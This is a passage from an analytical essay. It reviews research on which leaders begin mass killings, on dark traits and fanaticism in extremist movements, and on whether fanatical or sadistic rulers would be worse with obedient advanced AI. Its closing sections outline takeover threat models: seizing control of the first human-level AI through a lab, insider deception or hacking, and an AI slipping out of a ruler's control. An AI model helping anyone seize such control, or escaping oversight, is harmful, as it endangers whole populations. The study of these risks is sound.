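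Kim took his list of revolutionary leaders from the political scientist Jeff Colgan. It includes leaders who helped to change a government by armed force or mass protest, if the new government made radical changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property, religion and the official ideology. Stalin met this definition, but Khrushchev, who had only fought in the Red Army as a young man, did not. For mass killing, Kim used a standard list of genocides (attempts to destroy an ethnic or religious group) and politicides (attempts to destroy a political group). He counted only the year each began.

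| How the leader took power | Share of country-years | Mass killings begun | Per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By regular means | 70% | 16 | 0.3 |
| Irregularly, without a revolution | 17% | 8 | 0.8 |
| By revolution | 13% | 17 | 2.0 |

In the article's text, Kim counts 18 of the 41 mass killings under revolutionary leaders and reports this as 41 per cent. Eighteen of 41 is 44 per cent, but Kim's appendix lists 17, which is 41 per cent.

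Kim then controlled for civil and foreign wars in the previous year, income, level of democracy, recent changes of regime, ethnic diversity and the end of the Cold War. Missing data reduced the 41 cases to 32. The estimated yearly risk was 1.3 per cent under revolutionary leaders and 0.3 per cent under others. Civil war had a similar effect, raising the risk from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent. Leaders who took power irregularly without a revolution, mostly through coups, were not reliably more dangerous than those who took office by regular means.

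He also compared each country only with itself at other times, and the risk of mass killing was still higher under revolutionary leaders. Permanent features of a country, such as its geography, therefore cannot fully explain the difference, but a crisis could still have caused both the revolution and the killing.

The timing suggests that the chaos of revolution isn't entirely to blame, because the danger didn't simply fade as the new governments settled in. It was high in the first five years and lower in the next five, but then it rose again. Nine of the 17 killings began when the leader had been in power for ten to twenty years. By contrast, six of the eight begun by leaders who took power irregularly but without a revolution came within their first three years. Coup leaders seem to kill mostly while their hold on power is weak, whereas some revolutionaries start long after they have secured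 it, as Mao did with the Cultural Revolution.

### The part that ideology plays

The most direct evidence in the dispute between doctrine and character comes from dividing the revolutionary leaders by ideology. About half had an exclusionary ideology, a doctrine that justifies persecuting or removing a category of people, such as strict forms of Marxism-Leninism, rigid anti-communism and doctrines of ethnic superiority. Only these leaders had significantly higher odds of beginning a mass killing than leaders who had taken office by regular means, about seven times as high.

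For the other revolutionaries, the odds were less than twice as high, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 5 times, so Kim did not show that revolutionaries without such a doctrine are safe. But the gap between the two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026), which is good evidence that a revolutionary's beliefs matter. Leaders in both groups had overturned their countries' institutions, so a taste for risk can hardly be the only reason some of them killed.

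Kim acknowledges that he cannot say how much of the danger of mass killing comes from leaders' ideological ambition and how much from their attitudes to risk or past experience of violence. He tested ideology and violent revolution in separate models, so we do not know whether ideology would still have an effect among violent revolutionaries alone. He also did not measure personality. If malevolent people are drawn to violent doctrines, as Althaus and Baumann think, some of the effect he attributes to ideology would be due to the leaders' malevolence.

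Some of the coding is also open to question. Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr created the measure of exclusionary ideology and, with Monty Marshall, compiled the list of genocides and politicides, so hindsight may have affected their judgements of ideology, as it may have affected the historians' ratings of Hitler. Kim also cites the murders by Amin, a coup leader with little doctrine, as an example of killing after a revolution, so the category evidently includes more than committed ideologues.

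Kim compared ideologies only among revolutionary leaders, so he could not tell whether an exclusionary ideology is also dangerous in a dictator who is not a revolutionary. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, had already studied governments of all kinds. To avoid comparing unstable countries with stable ones, she included only countries in crisis, using 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide followed in 35 of them, and was about two and a half times as likely where the ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology.

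Ideology was one of six factors in Harff's model, along with past genocide, the extent of earlier upheaval, autocracy, an elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and low trade. Together they classified 74 per cent of the crises correctly. This is only slightly better than predicting "no genocide" every time, which would have been right in 72 per cent of cases but would have missed all 35 genocides. In *New Lessons Learned?*, Hazlett (2011) tested the model against newer data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustment. He also questioned two of its warning signs, past genocide and the ethnic character of the elite.

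The way studies define mass killing may also favour ideology as an explanation. Harff and Kim counted attempts to destroy a group, and a government with a doctrine about enemy groups is more likely to attempt this than a tyrant who kills whoever frightens him. *One for All*, a study of state violence and rebel movements, cites a broader count of 90 state-led campaigns between 1955 and 2005 that each killed at least 1,000 people, more than twice Kim's 41. Harff's list also leaves out one of the clearest cases of a murderous ruler without much doctrine, Macías of Equatorial Guinea, because the country had fewer than 500,000 people.

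### Long tenure, lost battles and coups

Some patterns that look like effects of character may have another cause. In *Leader Tenure, Genocide, and Politicide During Civil War*, Uzonyi (2022) found that leaders who had held office longer were more likely to commit genocide or politicide when they faced a civil war. He explains this by bargaining rather than by the corrupting effect of power. Rebels can hope that a new leader will make concessions, but they already know what a long-serving one will and will not accept. Because he has little left to offer that they would believe, he becomes more likely to try to destroy them and the civilians who support them.

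Uzonyi's example is General Ne Win, who by 1978 had led Burma for nearly 60 per cent of its independent history. Ne Win had spent years promoting an idea of national unity that the Rohingya rejected, and when they again pressed for independence he sent the army to arrest, torture and kill them. Bargaining may explain why he could not make a deal, but it explains less well why he attacked the Rohingya as a people when, as Uzonyi notes, their rebellion was much weaker than it had once been. His idea of who belonged to the nation probably mattered in that decision. Long-serving leaders have also survived every earlier plot and revolt, so they may have been more ruthless from the start.

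A ruler's tenure, ideology and character change slowly, if at all, so they don't explain well why killing starts in one month rather than another. In *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing*, Chesler and Verdeja (2025) tested seven kinds of sudden event as possible triggers. They covered all countries from 1989 to 2017 and checked whether mass killing followed each kind of event more often than chance would predict. The strongest triggers were serious government defeats on the battlefield and successful coups, especially in unstable autocracies with little rule of law. Peaceful protests, killings of civilians by rebels and wars spilling over from neighbouring countries did not generally set off mass killing.

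A battlefield defeat usually leaves the same person in charge, with the same character and beliefs, so mass killing that follows one is evidence that circumstances matter. A coup is harder to interpret because it changes both the leader and his situation. The new ruler may be crueller than the old one, or he may only be more afraid, which would fit van der Maat's finding that mass killing often follows signs of rivalry within the regime. Chesler and Verdeja also examined coup attempts, and the successful ones stood out as a risk for mass killing. If fear of a coup were enough to explain this, a failed attempt should be about as dangerous, since it leaves a frightened ruler in office. But plotters tend to succeed where the state is already falling apart, so whether a coup succeeds depends less on luck than whether an assassin hits his target.

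### Personalist regimes and the end of the killing

If a leader's character drives mass killing, its effect should be greatest in personalist regimes, where one person controls policy and appointments, but the evidence for this is weak. When Kim added the type of dictatorship to his model in a supplementary test, the estimated risk was no higher under personalist regimes than under those run by a party, and neither estimate was statistically significant. Revolutionary leaders were still associated with a higher risk than other leaders.

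Limits on a ruler's power may still matter. In *From Repression to Genocide*, Gates and Aydin (2008) report from their earlier work that such limits reduce mass killing, while wide political participation alone makes a government more likely to attack its own civilians. Kim also found a link between limits on power and less mass killing, but it became uncertain once he added his other controls, including a general democracy score that partly measures the same thing.

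Harff's dates also allow a rough check on whether killing stops when the leader goes. The killing in Uganda, Cambodia and Somalia ended when Amin, Pol Pot and Siad Barre lost power, but in each case an armed enemy had driven out the whole regime, not just the leader. In Uganda, the killing resumed within two years. Milton Obote returned as president in December 1980, and his government encouraged reprisals against ethnic groups it thought loyal to Amin. Harff estimates that 200,000 to 500,000 people died in this second round, compared with 50,000 to 400,000 under Amin.

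Natural deaths would make a cleaner test, but only two of the leaders Jones and Olken list died during an episode in Harff's data. In Iran, the killing continued for three years after Ayatollah Khomeini's death in 1989. In Angola, it lasted more than two decades after Agostinho Neto's death in 1979, though the rebels were killing civilians too. Killing has also stopped while the ruler stayed in power. Harff dates the end of the politicides in Chile and the Philippines to 1976, yet Augusto Pinochet ruled for another 13 years and Ferdinand Marcos for nearly ten. Neither man is likely to have become kinder in 1976, but by then both had crushed most of the opposition they were trying to destroy.

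### What a study of dark traits would need

None of these studies measured leaders' dark traits. Krcmaric and colleagues describe a field in which researchers record leaders' education, military service, occupation, gender, race and ethnicity, which are easier to find in biographies than evidence of sadism. The expert ratings by Coolidge and colleagues covered only three notorious dictators, and Ebner and Whitehouse's coding of speeches measures only narcissism, one of the four traits.

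A proper study would have to rate the cruelty of harmless rulers as well as murderous ones, using evidence from before they took power. Researchers would need to remove names and recognisable events so that the raters did not know who each leader was or what he later did. A separate group would rate how certain each leader was of his doctrine and whether it condemned a category of people. Researchers could then compare cruel and mild leaders who held the same doctrine, and fanatical and flexible leaders who were equally cruel.

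Even with perfect ratings, researchers might have too few cases. Suppose malevolent leaders held power in half of Kim's revolutionary country-years and malevolence doubled the risk of mass killing. We would expect about 11 of the 17 killings to have begun under them. A standard significance test would require at least 13, and even if the risk had doubled, there would be only about a 28 per cent chance of seeing that many. The study would probably miss the effect, even without trying to separate malevolence from fanaticism. Researchers could find more cases by going back before 1955, but for earlier rulers they would depend more on memoirs and chronicles whose writers already knew how the reign had ended.

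## Whether people with dark traits are drawn to extremist movements

In Kim's study, revolutionaries with an exclusionary ideology were the most likely to begin mass killings. Some of that danger may come from character, if cruel people seek out violent ideologies as cover for their cruelty. A movement can also make decent recruits cruel, in which case some of the harm attributed to their character comes from the movement's doctrine.

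### What the surveys find

In the largest survey on this question, *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence* (2026), Kunst, Besta and colleagues questioned 18,128 people in 58 countries. People high in psychopathy were more willing to use violence both to defend their group and to make it dominant. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people were especially inclined towards defensive violence. According to Scientific Frontline's *The two faces of extremism* (2026), the researchers' explanation is that calculating people may exploit the legitimacy of violence that looks protective. This would fit Leader Maynard's view that people who promote mass killing usually present it as self-defence.

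For *They choose violence* (2024), Alessandro Nai and Elizabeth Young showed 10,316 people in Argentina, Australia, Germany, Italy and the United States a made-up news story about an attack on a political opponent. The attack ranged from a punch to a shooting. Dolan (2024), in *New research connects dark personality traits with political violence in multiple countries*, reports that people low in sincerity, fairness and modesty were more supportive of the attack, though this pattern was clearer in Australia and the United States than in Germany and Italy. In a second survey, of 1,845 Americans, psychopathy was a particularly strong predictor of support. Most people in both surveys gave the attacks little support.

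Neither of these projects measured sadism, but Marija Čolić and Janko Međedović did in a survey of 540 adults, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Psychologists identify the dark traits behind an extremist mindset*. Sadism predicted support for ideological violence better than the other three dark traits did. Sadistic people were also more likely to justify violence by appealing to a divine or higher power. This is the most direct survey evidence that doctrine can serve as an excuse for cruelty. But the sample was disproportionately young, educated and female, and none of the participants came from a radical group.

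Part of the link between dark traits and support for violence may come from overlap between the questionnaires. Psychopathy questionnaires measure, in effect, whether hurting people bothers the respondent, and extremism questionnaires measure whether the respondent finds it acceptable to hurt enemies. Anyone who hates violence will score low on both. Psychopathy is also a poor proxy for sadism. *Psychopathy and Sadism* cites a meta-analysis in which scores on the standard clinical checklist for psychopathy correlated with sadism at only 0.24, or 0.36 for nonsexual sadism. Both figures are well below the 0.58 reported in *Sadism and Personality Disorders*.

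### What a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 means

Correlations between a personality trait and a political attitude are often about 0.2 or 0.3. To see what this means, imagine a town of 10,000 adults in which psychopathy and support for political violence both follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Chance that someone in the more psychopathic half is also in the half more supportive of violence | How many of the 100 strongest supporters of violence come from the most psychopathic 1,000 |
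|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 22 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 31 |

These correlations are almost useless for identifying dangerous individuals. Even with a correlation of 0.3, police who watched the 1,000 most psychopathic people would miss 69 of the 100 strongest supporters of violence, and 969 of the people they watched would not be among those supporters. But the same correlation could change the character of a movement. A movement that recruited only the 100 strongest supporters would have about three times as many highly psychopathic members as a random group of the same size.

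Using surveys to infer who joins extremist movements means assuming that the people who express support for violence are the ones who would join, which is doubtful. Romano and De Dreu (2026), in *Intentions poorly explain how and why people engage*, criticise Kunst and colleagues for relying on what people say they intend. Kunst and colleagues found that people who identified with liberal groups had stronger offensive intentions, but in games played for real stakes across 51 societies, conservatives spent slightly more on attacking others. Romano and De Dreu suggest that moral views may follow a person's readiness for violence instead of causing it. Attacking someone in a game is also very different from taking part in a massacre, but the players did have to give something up to attack.

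### Psychopathy among convicted terrorists

Psychologists once thought psychopathy was the main explanation of terrorism. In *Psychopathy and terrorist involvement*, Corner and Gill trace this idea to popular culture and poorly designed research. They examined case studies of terrorists with psychopathic traits and concluded that even these did not support psychopathy as a core explanation. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman made a stronger claim in 2004, that terrorism is a group phenomenon and looking for individual characteristics leads to "a dead end" (quoted in Corner, *Terrorism and Psychopathology*).

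Sageman's claim goes too far, but the evidence is inconsistent. Gill, Clemmow and colleagues, in *Systematic Review of Mental Health Problems and Violent Extremism*, found 25 studies that reported rates of mental health problems, which ranged from 0 to 57 per cent across 28 samples. Most mental health problems are unrelated to cruelty, so we could learn little about dark traits even from a reliable average.

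Studies with a comparison group are more useful. Dhumad, Candilis and colleagues compared 160 Iraqis convicted of terrorism with 65 convicted murderers and 88 ordinary people. The terrorists were less likely than the murderers to have antisocial personality disorder, a pattern of deceit, aggression and disregard for others that overlaps with psychopathy. They were also more likely to agree with statements justifying terrorism, as we would expect if belief mattered more in their crimes. But they were more likely than the ordinary people to have been persistently disobedient as children, which suggests some were already difficult before they joined. *Pathway to terrorist behaviors* (Cleary, Candilis and colleagues, 2023), a later study of Iraqi prisoners, found that those with more favourable attitudes to terrorism had committed more severe acts.

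European records suggest that dark traits are fairly common among jihadists, though full disorders are not. *Psychopathology of Young Terrorist Offenders, and the Interaction With Ideology and Grievances* (Duits, Alberda and Kempes, 2022) covers 166 convicted jihadists, of whom 106 had a psychiatric or psychological report. About 9 per cent of the 106 had a "cluster B" disorder, a category that includes antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder, and 39 per cent had at least some of the traits. There was no comparison group, and courts may be more likely to order a report on someone who seems disturbed. Many of these people had joined or helped a terrorist group without killing anyone.

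Personality may matter more for some activities in extremist groups than for others. *Beyond binary* (Seaward, Marchment and colleagues, 2024) examined 404 people whom the British authorities had referred to a mental health service over fears of extremism. Personality disorders were associated with violent behavior, which in this study included planning an attack or trying to fight abroad. The link may not hold elsewhere, because everyone in the sample was suspected of having a mental health or similar need.

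### Colombian paramilitaries

Few psychologists have tested people who have killed on a large scale. *Outcome-oriented moral evaluation in terrorists* (Baez, Herrera and colleagues, 2017) tested 66 imprisoned members of a right-wing paramilitary group in Colombia, who had killed an average of 33 people each. It compared them with 66 men of similar age and education from the same region who had no criminal past.

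All the men read short stories and rated how acceptable the main character's action was. In one story, Grace puts white powder in her friend's coffee. One version has her think the powder is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. In another, she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. The ordinary men thought the failed poisoning was worse than the fatal accident, while the paramilitaries thought the accident was worse because they paid more attention to the result than to Grace's intention. A separate group of imprisoned murderers with no terrorist background answered like the ordinary men.

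These answers do not look like psychopathy, because criminal psychopaths in earlier research with the same stories were unusually lenient about accidents, while the paramilitaries were unusually harsh. But the paramilitaries were worse at recognising anger, sadness and disgust in other people, and they reported more "proactive" aggression, which means hurting people to get something. They were no more likely than the other men to lash out when provoked. This suggests cold, deliberate violence, but Baez and colleagues did not measure psychopathy directly.

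The paramilitaries' average score for proactive aggression, the use of violence to get what one wants, was only 4.3 out of 24, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary men. A score that low is hard to believe for men who had each killed dozens of people. If the questionnaire can be this inaccurate for convicted killers, we should be cautious about its results for other people.

Ideology also seems to have played a small part in recruitment. Baez and colleagues cite evidence that only about 13 per cent of former paramilitaries joined for ideological reasons, and that most joined for money. An armed group can therefore recruit men who will kill even if it offers them little ideology. We cannot tell from the study whether these men were callous before they joined, because the researchers met them only after years of killing and imprisonment.

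### Joining, recruitment, promotion and change

Dark traits could become common in a movement in four ways, and each requires a different kind of study to detect it.

| Process | How it would work | What would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| People choose a movement | Someone who likes violence looks for a group that approves of it | Testing young people before any of them join, then comparing those who join with those who had the same opportunity |
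| The movement chooses people | Recruiters look for ruthless people, or reject them as unreliable | Comparing accepted and rejected applicants |
| Promotion | Brutal members rise faster | Following people who joined at the same time and comparing those who rise with those who don't |
| Membership changes people | Killing gets easier, or even enjoyable, with practice | Testing the same people before and after they join, ideally where chance decided who joined |

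Studies of convicted terrorists don't separate attraction to a movement from selection by the group, promotion within it, and the effects of membership, because they examine people only afterwards. A low rate of psychopathy may reflect rejection by the group rather than a lack of interest in joining, since an underground group has good reason to turn away someone impulsive and disloyal who might get everyone arrested. If the rate is high, the cause may have attracted psychopaths, but the group may instead have promoted its cruellest members or made its members cruel.

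The case studies include examples of most of these processes. Duch said that the teenagers he trained became cruel, and former Khmer Rouge cadres recalled that brutality improved a man's chances of promotion. *The Transformation of Mohamed Atta* describes a possible change in one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Atta had been a sensitive young man who rejected violence and called jihadist terrorists "brainless, irresponsible people". But one man's life cannot show how common such changes are, and people who knew him may have missed what he was hiding.

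Researchers can isolate the effect of membership when a group takes people by force. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in Uganda, abducted tens of thousands of young people, many more or less at random from villages it raided. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan compared abducted youths with others from the same area. They found psychological distress among those exposed to severe violence, whether or not they had been fighters. They studied schooling, work and mental health, so we can't tell from their results whether forced service made anyone sadistic, but researchers could use the same approach to find out.

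### Joining for meaning or loyalty

Many researchers think that ordinary motives explain extremism better than dark traits do. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that people become extremists because they want to matter. In his account, someone who feels humiliated or insignificant meets a group that offers respect and teaches him that violence will earn it. A clerk who has lost his job and his standing in the neighbourhood could be drawn in by the chance to become a hero defending his people, even if he doesn't enjoy hurting anyone.

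The evidence that psychological needs draw people to extremism is no stronger than the evidence that dark traits do. *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism*, a meta-analysis of needs such as belonging and certainty, found that extremism had a correlation of 0.21 with wanting such needs met and −0.09 with having them met. Needs were positively associated with Islamist extremism but negatively with far-left extremism, so the same motive may not explain every movement.

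The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Ángel Gómez put more weight on loyalty and belief. Their "devoted actor" combines sacred values with identity fusion, the feeling of being one with a group. In 2015 they and their colleagues interviewed men fighting Islamic State near the front line in northern Iraq. The fighters most willing to make sacrifices put their sacred values above even their families. The devoted actor is close to Katsafanas's fanatic, but may also be someone defending his village against fanatics.

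A study in Libya shows how strong such loyalty can be. During the 2011 uprising against Muammar Gaddafi, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 members of revolutionary battalions, most of whom had been civilians a few months earlier. Almost all felt fused with both their family and their battalion. When the researchers made them choose, nearly half of the front-line fighters said they were closer to the battalion, compared with just over a quarter of members in support roles. The survey could not determine whether fighting together had created this bond or the most devoted men had volunteered for the front.

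Fusion alone does not make people violent. Ebner and Whitehouse argue that it makes people willing to fight and die only when their group seems threatened, and that fused people often help others peacefully. They also compared the writings of terrorists with those of activists and extremists who never turned to violence. The terrorists combined fusion with a belief that a demonised enemy threatened their group, and they accepted violence in its defence. Even so, most research on fusion measures willingness to fight or die for a group, and many soldiers who would die for their comrades would refuse to murder civilians.

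Dark traits and a search for meaning can also occur in the same person. Among the adult jihadists studied by Duits and colleagues, 48 per cent of those with cluster B traits expressed anger about injustice, compared with 23 per cent of those without them. A narcissist may be quicker to feel humiliated and so more eager for a cause that promises revenge. If so, his character helped to create his grievance, and the two are not competing explanations for why he joined.

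### Leaders and followers

Most of this research is about followers, who may be quite different from leaders. *Psychopathology in Dutch women with terrorist behaviours* describes 14 female offenders whose most common problems included naivety and being easily influenced. Those traits might make someone more likely to join a movement but would be unlikely to help her lead it.

Promotion could make leaders much darker than their followers even if recruits were typical of the population. Suppose one recruit in ten has strong dark traits, and such people are one and a half times as likely as others to win each promotion. Among people promoted five times, 46 per cent would have strong dark traits. Nobody has measured the real advantage, and in some movements it may be zero or negative. The example shows only that we could infer little about a movement's leaders from a low rate of dark traits among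 its ordinary members.

Promotion also cannot explain founders, such as Lenin, who started their movements at the top. Most evidence about founders comes from profiles written at a distance. Ebner and Whitehouse cite the psychiatrist Jerrold Post, who pioneered the CIA's profiling of foreign leaders and described Osama bin Laden as aggressively narcissistic. Post already knew what bin Laden had done, so his profile has the same hindsight problem as the historians' ratings of Hitler. The Nuremberg prisoners are among the very few leaders of murderous regimes whom psychologists have tested in person.

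## Which kind of ruler would be worse with advanced AI

Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot personally killed few people, if any. They needed policemen, clerks, drivers and guards, who had to believe in the killing, profit from it or be afraid to refuse. A doctrine could supply that belief, so it was useful even to a ruler who did not share it.

Intent-aligned AI reliably does what the person directing it wants. If such systems could do the work of officials, police and soldiers, a ruler would no longer have to persuade, pay or frighten the people who do it now. The imaginary president who needed 60 of his 100 police chiefs for a massacre could replace all of them with AI, and would not have to invent an uprising to get their cooperation.

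The historical record may therefore be a poor guide to which rulers would be most dangerous with advanced AI. Fanatical actors account for 69 per cent of the deaths in the 2026 count, but this may be partly because doctrines are good at recruiting helpers. If AI let rulers do without recruits, fanatics would lose this advantage over sadists without a doctrine. AI would help fanatics too, since machines could replace people who might avoid killing, as some policemen did at Józefów by slipping away from the firing squad.

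Readers of Tom Davidson's 2025 essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* discussed this question on the forum LessWrong. One argued that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation, and that without such limits he might plausibly have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity. Another replied that, beyond physical comfort, people mostly want something from other people, such as love or fear, so a ruler would have reason to keep some alive. This offers little reassurance, because a sadist also wants something from other people.

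AI systems in December 2026 are well short of this. They can do much of a programmer's or a clerk's work with little supervision, but robots cannot police a city or replace an army, and developers cannot yet make AI systems follow instructions reliably. People still run the power stations and chip factories that the systems depend on. Mass surveillance is closer. *Alignment to Evil*, by the blogger Tetraspace, mentions a dispute over whether the AI company Anthropic may forbid the US military to use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans. A government that can read everyone's messages by machine needs fewer informers, though it still needs people to make arrests.

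### Why fanatics might be worse

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that what powerful people want for its own sake matters more as technology improves. In a reply to a reader, Althaus adds that if AI brings abundance and nobody needs a job, political disagreements may be much more about ultimate values than about how to create jobs.

Selfish wants are fairly easy to satisfy. A dictator who wants palaces, admiration and safety could have them all for a tiny part of a very advanced economy's output. Althaus et al. suggest that most people, from a selfish point of view, would be happy with a galaxy or two. Someone who believes that the whole universe must obey God's law has no such stopping point. Althaus et al. quote Jeremy Bentham, who wrote of fanaticism that "it is never glutted". Some doctrines are less ambitious, though, and a fanatic who only wanted to purify his own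 nation might leave everyone else alone.

A ruler whose wants are limited is also easier to bargain with. If a selfish ruler runs his economy in a way that causes terrible suffering because it is 1 per cent cheaper, other powers could get him to stop by paying him slightly more than he saves. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an earlier post, makes this point about purely selfish people and argues that trade is much harder with anyone who values suffering itself, whether from sadism or from belief. But in the later essay, Althaus and his co-authors suggest that malevolent people are probably easier to buy off than fanatics, because most of their wants are self-centred and opportunistic. A fanatic may see even negotiating as a betrayal. Some doctrines also leave no room for compromise, such as the Nazis' goal of a world without Jews.

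Fanatics are also more likely than sadists to approve of their own desires. Some people with dark traits dislike their cruel urges and would remove them if they could, while others regard empathy as weakness. Nobody knows how common each group is. A fanatic tends to be proud of his aims, and if he could change himself, he might choose to become more devout and less willing to compromise. Unless evidence could change his mind, an AI that served his considered wishes might be no safer than one that followed his orders.

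### Why sadists might be worse

A fanatic who only wants his enemies gone has no reason to hurt anyone once they are gone, but a sadist wants the suffering itself, so he has a reason to keep his victims alive and go on hurting them even after he has won.

Sadistic rulers used to face practical limits. Bokassa needed guards to arrest the schoolchildren who died in 1979, and French troops deposed him a few months later. If machines had guarded his prisons and borders, perhaps neither his own people nor a foreign army could have stopped him.

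A sadist may be easier to satisfy than a fanatic. He enjoys the suffering he sees or knows about, and he can pay attention to only so many people, so ten thousand victims may please him little more than ten. A fanatic who believes that justice requires every sinner to suffer wants them all punished, including those he will never see. Some sadists might also be satisfied with AI characters that only acted as if they were in pain, though others would want the pain to be real.

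A fanatic wants suffering as well as victory if he is also a retributivist, someone who believes that the suffering of wrongdoers is good in itself. Most people believe this to some degree, but they want to punish relatively few people and do not want the punishment to last forever. A fanatic may count everyone who rejects his creed as a wrongdoer, and if his creed includes an eternal hell, he may see no reason for the punishment to end. He then values suffering for its own sake, as a sadist does, but wants far more people to suffer.

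Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and they expect most believers to find the idea blasphemous. But they worry that a few fanatics might see it as a way to make scripture come true. They also point out that the wish to inflict such suffering need not be religious. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, though he insists he would never want to act on it.

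### How many people say they would create a hell

Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common such wishes are. They analysed only the 1,084 who passed two attention checks, said they had answered honestly, gave a plausible age and did not badly contradict themselves. Participants rated three statements about eternal punishment on a seven-point scale.

The researchers counted people as consistent supporters only if they agreed with a statement and also said that the most evil people should feel unbearable pain "forever" and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

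| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Religion can't fully explain these answers, because China, where most people are atheists or agnostics, was in the higher group. More than half of participants also thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves eternal pain, and a quarter thought that at least 7 per cent does.

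The wish to create a hell correlated at 0.25 with sadism, measured with a questionnaire that does not mention anyone deserving to suffer. The wish correlated at 0.26 to 0.37 with agreement with several statements related to fanaticism. The highest correlation was for the statement that society should always follow the participant's core beliefs, whether or not other people agree. These figures are too close together to show that fanaticism matters more than sadism. They may also all be too high, because some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says.

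The survey has more serious problems. In Pakistan only 13 per cent of participants met the criteria for inclusion, and even those often gave inconsistent answers. About 51 per cent of them agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 per cent also chose "forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. In the four non-Western samples, 51 to 57 per cent agreed with the hell statement alone, compared with 18 to 20 per cent of the British and Americans, who came from a different recruitment service. The differences between countries may therefore partly reflect how carefully people answered or how translators worded the questions. None of the samples was representative of its country. Stricter rules, which left 748 people, produced similar but slightly less punitive results.

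The survey is reasonable evidence that the wish for eternal punishment is not extremely rare, but the percentages are unreliable. It is also weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power, since ticking a box is easy and has no consequences. Althaus and his co-authors reply that giving an order to a sufficiently powerful AI might be as quick and abstract as answering a survey. That is a good reason not to dismiss the answers, though a ruler would have longer to think about the order and could see its results.

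### The ruler who is both

Some rulers are both fanatical and cruel, as Hitler seems to have been. Such a ruler's doctrine would give him a large class of victims and a reason to refuse any bargain, and his sadism would give him a reason to keep those victims alive.

A doctrine can also restrain a sadist. An SS court sent Max Täubner to prison partly for the savagery of his killings, and Islamic State told slave owners to be kind to their captives. But even these weak rules depended on superiors who could punish a subordinate. A ruler whose AI systems obeyed only him would have no superior, and he could ignore any part of the doctrine that restrained him.

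### An illustrative comparison

We can compare a fanatic who has no strong dark traits with a sadist who has no doctrine by multiplying the chance that each gains control, the share of people he targets, how badly they suffer and for how long. All the numbers below are invented and are for a world of 8 billion people. Severity is measured from 0 to 1, where 1 is unbearable pain.

| | Fanatic | Sadist | Both |
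|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of gaining control | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of people targeted | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Severity | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration | 10 years | 50 years | 50 years |
| Expected years of unbearable pain | 80 million | 40 million | 200 million |

The fanatic's total, for example, is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 10 × 8 billion = 80 million. The ruler who is both fanatical and sadistic has the highest total, even though he is the least likely to gain control. His total would match the fanatic's only if his chance of gaining control fell to 0.2 per cent.

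The ranking of the fanatic and the sadist is much less stable.

| Change to the assumptions | Fanatic | Sadist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 million | 40 million |
| The fanatic kills his victims within a year | 8 million | 40 million |
| The fanatic spares converts, so he targets only 2% of people | 16 million | 40 million |
| The sadist targets 10% of people | 80 million | 400 million |
| AI makes the sadist four times as likely to gain control | 80 million | 160 million |
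| Both keep their victims alive for 1,000 years | 8 billion | 800 million |

The sadist would be worse if the fanatic only wants his enemies dead or converted, or if a sadist no longer needs followers to gain control. The fanatic would be much worse if he wants his enemies to suffer for as long as possible. Even a 1 per cent chance that he would keep his victims alive for 1,000 years instead of 10 would roughly double his expected total, to about 160 million. This helps explain why Althaus and his co-authors are so worried about eternal punishment even though they think any particular route to it is unlikely.

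The comparison counts pain but not lost life, so it understates the harm of a quick massacre. If the fanatic killed a tenth of humanity and each victim lost 40 years, a 2 per cent chance of this would amount to 640 million expected years of lost life. For someone who cares mainly about deaths, the fanatic is therefore a greater concern than the table suggests.

### Whether such rulers would gain control

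*Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists ways a malevolent person could get control of the first AI as capable as a human. He could run a laboratory that develops it, perhaps with stolen research, be a key employee of the leading laboratory, hold a political office with power over that laboratory, or hack the system from outside. A sadist without followers might do best as an employee, which depends more on deception than on mass support. A fanatical movement would have a better chance of taking over a government first. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Davidson discusses how AI could enable tiny groups to seize power. That would make a large movement less of an advantage.

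Such rulers may never succeed. Among today's authoritarian states, Althaus and his co-authors consider only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly fanatical, and these produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's economic output. The leading AI companies are American. Fanatics are also bad at forming alliances and tend to reject inconvenient science. But they could steal a finished system, and they might not need to control the whole world. In January 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that advanced AI would leave several competing powers. A fanatical state that could defend itself might then survive indefinitely and do what it liked to its own people.

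Tetraspace suggests that authoritarian rulers may fail because they punish people who bring bad news. If researchers are afraid to say that an AI is not under control, the ruler may lose control of it, and everyone may die. Stalin promoted Lysenko, whose false theories held back Soviet farming, but he also employed competent physicists, who built him an atomic bomb. Tetraspace adds that capable researchers might serve a dictator because they feared that less capable ones would get everyone killed. The dictator would still depend on them while they built the system, but they would have a reason to help him even if they neither believed his doctrine nor enjoyed cruelty.

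### Human takeover and AI takeover

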